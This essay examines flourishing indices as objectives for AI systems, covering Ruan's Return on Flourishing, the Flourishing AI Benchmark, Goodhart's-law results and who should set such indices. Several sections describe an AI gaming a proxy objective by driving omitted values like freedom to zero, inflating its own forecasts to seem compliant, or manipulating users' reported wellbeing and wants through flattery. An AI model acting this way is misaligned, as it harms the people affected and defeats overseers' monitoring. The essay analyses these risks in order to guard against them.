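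Flourishing then changes over time with what AI systems do (*AI*), how institutions work (*I*) and the state of the environment (*E*):

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + \Delta F(AI_t, I_t, E_t)$$

Return on Flourishing, or RoF, divides the change by the resources spent, *C*, as a return on investment does with profit:

$$\text{RoF} = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}$$

Finally, Ruan and colleagues propose that AI systems maximise a mixture of flourishing and a conventional goal *Π*, such as profit or engagement:

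$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F$$

They expect *β* to move towards 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal.

They don't want anyone to approve an AI system on the strength of a positive return alone. A system should normally meet five conditions:

1. Its return on flourishing is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold that people agreed in advance.
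3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds under other weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about what caused the change.
5. The system does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical service company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the company makes money. But the workers have less autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and sense of meaning in their work. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the system and test it again, even though a manager who looked only at the business case would call it a success. The company could guarantee retraining or new posts, give workers a say in how they use the AI, and share the gains with them.

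The proposal has not yet been tested in the field, and its weights are uncalibrated. Ruan and colleagues do not claim that RoF is ready to serve as an AI system's reward function.

### Where the formulas and the rules disagree

The weighted sum lets gains in one dimension or for one person offset losses in another, which conditions 2 and 3 are meant to prevent. Suppose the 2,000 workers each lose 0.10 of flourishing, while 50,000 customers each gain 0.01 from faster service. The workers lose 200 points and the customers gain 500, so the sum rises. It would fall only if each worker were weighted more than 2.5 times as heavily as each customer. The formula and the conditions can be used together if the conditions come first, but a company that published only its RoF would report this outcome as a success.

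The RoF formula also compares flourishing before and after, whereas condition 1 asks for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose flourishing rises from 0.60 to 0.62 in offices that adopt the AI, and from 0.60 to 0.63 in offices that haven't adopted it yet. The formula gives a positive return, although the AI seems to have cost its users 0.01. To match condition 1, the top of the fraction should be the change with AI minus the change without it:

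$$\text{RoF} = \frac{\Delta F_{\text{with AI}} - \Delta F_{\text{without AI}}}{C_t}$$

In the workplace example, the units that adopt the AI later provide this comparison. But workers in those units know they will get it too. If that makes them worry about their jobs, their scores drop and the AI looks better than it is.

A ratio is also a poor way to choose between projects of different sizes. A project that raises flourishing by 0.001 for $10,000 has twice the return of one that raises it by 0.05 for $1 million, though the larger project raises flourishing fifty times as much. The mixed objective has a problem with units, because if *Π* is profit in dollars and *F* runs from 0 to 1, a profit of $10 million can outweigh any change in flourishing even when *β* is 1. Flourishing dominates only if *α* is tiny, and Ruan and colleagues don't specify how *α* should change.

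The most serious gap is personal freedom, which is not among the six dimensions. The company in the workplace example measures autonomy, and civic participation is an indicator of relational well-being, but a collapse of freedom would have only a weak effect on the total. Suppose the invented societies' scores for abundance, health and purpose are used as their financial, physical and spiritual scores, and the other three dimensions are set at 0.8. With equal weights, Shared abundance then scores 0.83 and Comfort without freedom 0.82. A threshold of 0.3 on every dimension would not help, because the table would no longer include the 0.05 for freedom, and the lowest remaining score is 0.5.

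### Agency, and where a floor belongs

In a companion paper on value, Ruan defines the value of an AI system as the lasting difference the system makes to what people and communities are able to do and be. That value includes agency, which requires that people have real options, understand the consequences, and are able to refuse, to leave and to change their minds about what they want.

The theory also has four kinds of floor, which protect basic goods (such as health and material security), agency, the planet, and minorities who might suffer severe harm for small gains to many others. Institutions may trade one dimension for another above the floors but not below them.

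A future with comfort but no freedom would fall below the agency floor however well it did on everything else, so the reply repairs the omission in principle. Someone still has to decide how to measure agency and where to set its floor, because Ruan deliberately presents the theory without equations and leaves such choices to public decision.

Ruan lists several ways to enforce a floor, including penalties, hard limits and vetoes. The choice matters when an AI system makes the decisions. Suppose a system chooses policies for a city, and the floor for freedom is 0.3. If the builder subtracts 0.2 from the score of any policy that breaches the floor, the system will still choose a breach that gains more than 0.2 elsewhere. If the builder instead removes every policy that breaches the floor before the system compares the rest, no gain can offset a breach, so a floor should be enforced this way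 rather than through the score.

A hard limit still depends on forecasts, since almost any policy has some chance of pushing freedom below 0.3. The builder has to set an acceptable chance, say 1%, and a system that makes its own forecasts could appear to meet the limit by being too optimistic. Independent forecasters would reduce this risk. People could also keep a veto, but only over decisions that are few and slow enough for them to review.

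A floor also needs a rule for people who are already below it. An AI tutor might raise a group's score from 0.10 to 0.25. The group would still be under the floor, but blocking the tutor would only hurt the group. A more sensible rule is to reject a system if it pushes people below the floor or makes life worse for people already there.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

One flourishing index for AI models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, is already in use. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues developed it for Gloo, a US technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, and describe it in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). Its seven dimensions are VanderWeele's six domains plus faith and spirituality.

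The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Roughly seven in ten are questions with a correct answer, such as exam questions on medicine, philosophy or personal finance. The others ask for advice, such as how to tell whether you are becoming too isolated. Language models playing the role of experts, such as financial professionals, rate the advice.

Each dimension has three component scores: the share of correct answers (*O*), the rating of advice on that dimension (*S*), and the rating of answers to questions on other dimensions that also touch on it (*T*). The benchmark takes geometric means twice:

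$$s_d = (O_d\, S_d\, T_d)^{1/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{overall score} = \Big(\prod_{d=1}^{7} s_d\Big)^{1/7}$$

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, and a small Llama model came last with 44. No model reached the target of 90, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. The models averaged 81 for finances and 72 for health, but only 56 for meaning and 35 for faith.

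The geometric mean is supposed to stop strength in one dimension from hiding weakness in another, but here it made much less difference than the decision to include faith. The top model scored 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 for everything else. An arithmetic mean would have raised its overall score from 72 to 73, while leaving out faith would have raised it to 78.

The geometric mean has a larger effect when one component is very low. GPT-4o mini scored 34 for character because it answered only 6% of the character questions correctly, though the judges gave its advice 85 and 82. These questions describe two situations and ask which involve clear wrongdoing. There are four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right and raise the score to about 56. A result this far below chance may reflect how the model handles the question format more than it reflects the model's moral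 advice.

The scoring rules also give the same minimum score to harmful advice and to replies that avoid the question, so a developer who trained a model on this score would have little reason to teach it when to refuse.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a later benchmark that rates answers from a specifically Christian point of view. The paper summarizes the original results as scores between the high 40s and high 80s, but the overall scores in the original table run from 44 to 72. Neither range covers the models people use in late 2026.

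The benchmark's main limitation, which newer models would not solve, is that it rates a single reply to each question without checking whether a person follows the advice or how she is doing a year later. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require following people over time. Advice does seem to have effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

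Some researchers do measure how AI affects people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for example, describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being chatbot. Ruan and colleagues want more trials to include people who don't use AI at all, since comparing two chatbots can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

A model's effects also depend on who uses it and how. Ruan imagines two firms with identical AI systems that halve the human work needed for each unit of output. One lays people off quickly and monitors those who remain, and the other shortens the working week and shares the profits. The model would get the same benchmark score in both firms.

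### What happens when an index becomes a target

A measure can stop being useful once people or machines try to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this law for AI systems whose objective leaves something out.

In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The AI system's objective counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. It maximizes its objective, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

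If such a world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the index includes.

In a small example, a society divides 12 units of resources between abundance, health and freedom. The true value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit given to one area helps less than the one before. The index is the same sum without freedom. The table shows one path the system could take.

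| Stage | Abundance | Health | Freedom | Index | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 2 units unused | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| All units in use | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Some freedom sacrificed | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| No freedom left | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The index rises at every stage, but the true value rises only while the system is starting to use idle resources, and then falls below its starting point. Anyone who tested the index during the first stage would have found that it worked well.

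Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without limit. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of a state *s*, and let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that the state is feasible. The theorem requires the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

to be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every level *u*. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can have this effect. The true value then eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

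In the table, the loss stops when freedom reaches 0. Suppose freedom could become negative, perhaps through constant surveillance, and each unit below 0 subtracted one point from the true value. With freedom at −10, abundance and health could each have 11 units. The index would be 6.63 and the true value −3.37.

These assumptions don't always hold. Health and freedom may support each other, since free people can complain about bad hospitals. A system may also stop optimizing well before it reaches the maximum. And if scores cannot go below 0, as in most quality-of-life indices, losses are limited, though a complete loss of freedom would still be severe.

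Adding the missing dimension is not always enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) examines objectives that count everything people care about but at the wrong rates, such as *a* + 2*b* when people value 2*a* + *b*. For any outcome in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse, some objective of this kind leads there, however little people value that outcome. None of the three inhabited AI futures in the invented example beats another on every dimension, so an index that includes freedom can still put Comfort without freedom first, as it did with the weights based on how common each deprivation is.

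Even an index with the right dimensions and weights can mislead if it is measured with error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If a system picks the highest-scoring of a million policies, the winner may be excellent, or it may have an unusually large error in its favour. The problem is mild if the errors follow a bell curve, but if huge errors are much more common than hugely good policies, the top scores come mostly from errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that raising the measure further then becomes useless and, in more extreme cases, harmful.

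An index does not always fail under optimisation pressure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) also defines a case in which the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues which implies that any non-trivial proxy has exploits, though a particular system may not find them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that designers should test a proxy under the pressures it will face, because a correlation in existing data is weak evidence of how the proxy will behave when a system maximises it.

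Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to make the system leave all omitted attributes unchanged. In the example, freedom would stay at 4 and the system would stop at the best possible division. This is hard because designers would have to protect things they had not thought to list.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective, so that the system always works on whatever people would gain most from. When the society has 5 units of abundance, 5 of health and 2 of freedom, an extra unit of freedom is worth the most, so people would add freedom to the index and the system would start restoring it. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. People in Comfort without freedom could no longer insist on a change, so the power to revise the index needs protection that doesn't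 depend on the index.

### Raising the score without improving lives

An AI system can raise its score on the index by changing the world. If it talks to people, it can also do so by changing their answers or what they want.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment with chatbots that either sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking chatbots left people in a better mood after a conversation, by about 2.5 percentage points. The benefit faded with repeated use, and people's psychosocial health did not improve. A developer who judged the chatbots by mood after each conversation would have rated the relationship-seeking ones higher.

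People's choices can be as misleading as their moods. Ruan and colleagues describe a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to use chatbots that differed in how much they flattered users. After three weeks, people with the more flattering chatbots had become less satisfied with meeting others in person and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company could take their return as proof that the chatbot was good for them, even though it had helped create their need for it.

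Ruan asks for safeguards on systems that can create the wants they satisfy, and these safeguards should grow stricter with the system's influence. People should at least know about the influence, be able to reverse it, and still endorse the resulting wants on reflection. Somebody should also measure people's well-being independently of how much they use the system.

Combining surveys with records, as Flourishing Metrics does, provides some protection against manipulation. A chatbot could persuade an injured worker to report that she feels fine, but that wouldn't change the record of her injury. Records can be manipulated too, though. An employer's AI system could reduce sick days by making workers afraid to take them, and their health would appear to have improved.

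### Monitoring or optimising

These problems are a reason to use an index to monitor AI systems rather than as their objective. The best argument for using one as an objective is that an AI system will pursue some objective anyway. Ruan and colleagues point out that most current systems optimise adoption, engagement, efficiency or financial return. These are proxies too, and optimising a flawed flourishing index might do less damage than optimising engagement.

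There are also intermediate uses, in which more and more depends on the score.

| Use of the index | What follows from a low score | A likely source of misleading scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | People investigate and decide what to do | Late or missing data |
| Approval | The developer has to redesign the system | Testing many designs until one passes by luck |
| Payment | The company earns less | Choosing convenient users, dates or indicators |
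| Training | The AI system's behaviour changes automatically | Any gap between the index and people's lives |

A developer that tests many designs can win approval by luck alone. If it tests 20 designs that do no good, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A regulator could require the developer to register every test in advance and repeat any successful test on new users.

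Monitoring is most useful for slow harms. Ruan notes that a gradual loss of trust, skills or human contact may never trigger a conventional safety alarm. But a warning helps only if someone can respond to it. Before deployment, regulators and developers could agree on which declines, and of what size, would lead to an investigation or the withdrawal of the system. Otherwise a company can always blame the decline on housing costs or the economy.

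Once a developer trains a system on an index, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the system is doing good. The developer could train on some indicators and leave others to outside auditors, who could change them regularly. If the training indicators rise while the auditors' indicators stay flat, the system is probably improving its scores more than people's lives.

Ruan warns against using the theory of value as a single reward and recommends several layers instead: hard limits for safety and rights, separate indicators, public control over weights and thresholds, independent monitoring, and reversible deployment. This is more cautious than the formula that mixes profit and flourishing, and it fits the evidence better. An index can already help people notice a problem, but without calibrated weights or field trials, they have little reason to let a powerful system maximise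 it.

### Who may set the index

Whoever sets the index decides what the AI system should count as a good life. Developers are an obvious choice because they know the system, but they profit from a high score. In the workplace example, a company could offset its workers' losses simply by counting more customers. Ruan argues that the more consequential a system is, the less legitimate it is for its developer alone to define its values. Ruan and colleagues want the people affected by the system to help set the thresholds and weights.

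Each user of a personal assistant could choose her own weights, since most of the effects fall on her. A religious user could give faith a high weight and her neighbour could leave it out, which would avoid much of the dispute over the Flourishing AI Benchmark. This doesn't work for a system that allocates hospital beds or recommends laws, because one person's weights would affect everybody else. People need a shared procedure for choosing the weights of such a system.

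A vote or a citizens' assembly would give the weights some democratic authority, but a majority could undervalue what matters to a minority. A government could also drop political freedom from the index shortly before its record on freedom got worse. Ruan recognises that states, companies, experts and majorities can all capture an index, and suggests independent measurement bodies, public methods, protection for minorities and a right of appeal. These safeguards depend on courts and other institutions that the government doesn't control.

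No single electorate covers all the users of an AI system that people use in many countries. Countries could agree on a few minimum standards, such as freedom from manipulation and the right to refuse, and decide locally how to weight everything above those minimums. Even the minimums would be controversial in places where people value obedience more than choice.

Some critics would call any official index of the good life paternalistic, whoever sets it. Ruan replies that leaving everything to people's preferences isn't neutral either, because existing wealth and institutions shape those preferences. The realistic alternative is often a set of values a company has chosen privately. This is a good argument for making the values public, but it doesn't justify imposing one set on people who reject it. Ruan therefore wants communities to be able to try different approaches, and thinks researchers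 should test how each procedure affects the resulting priorities.

Ruan also suggests a sunset clause, under which an index expires unless people renew it. The clause would protect later generations from the mistakes of the people who wrote the index, as long as those generations still had the power to let it expire.
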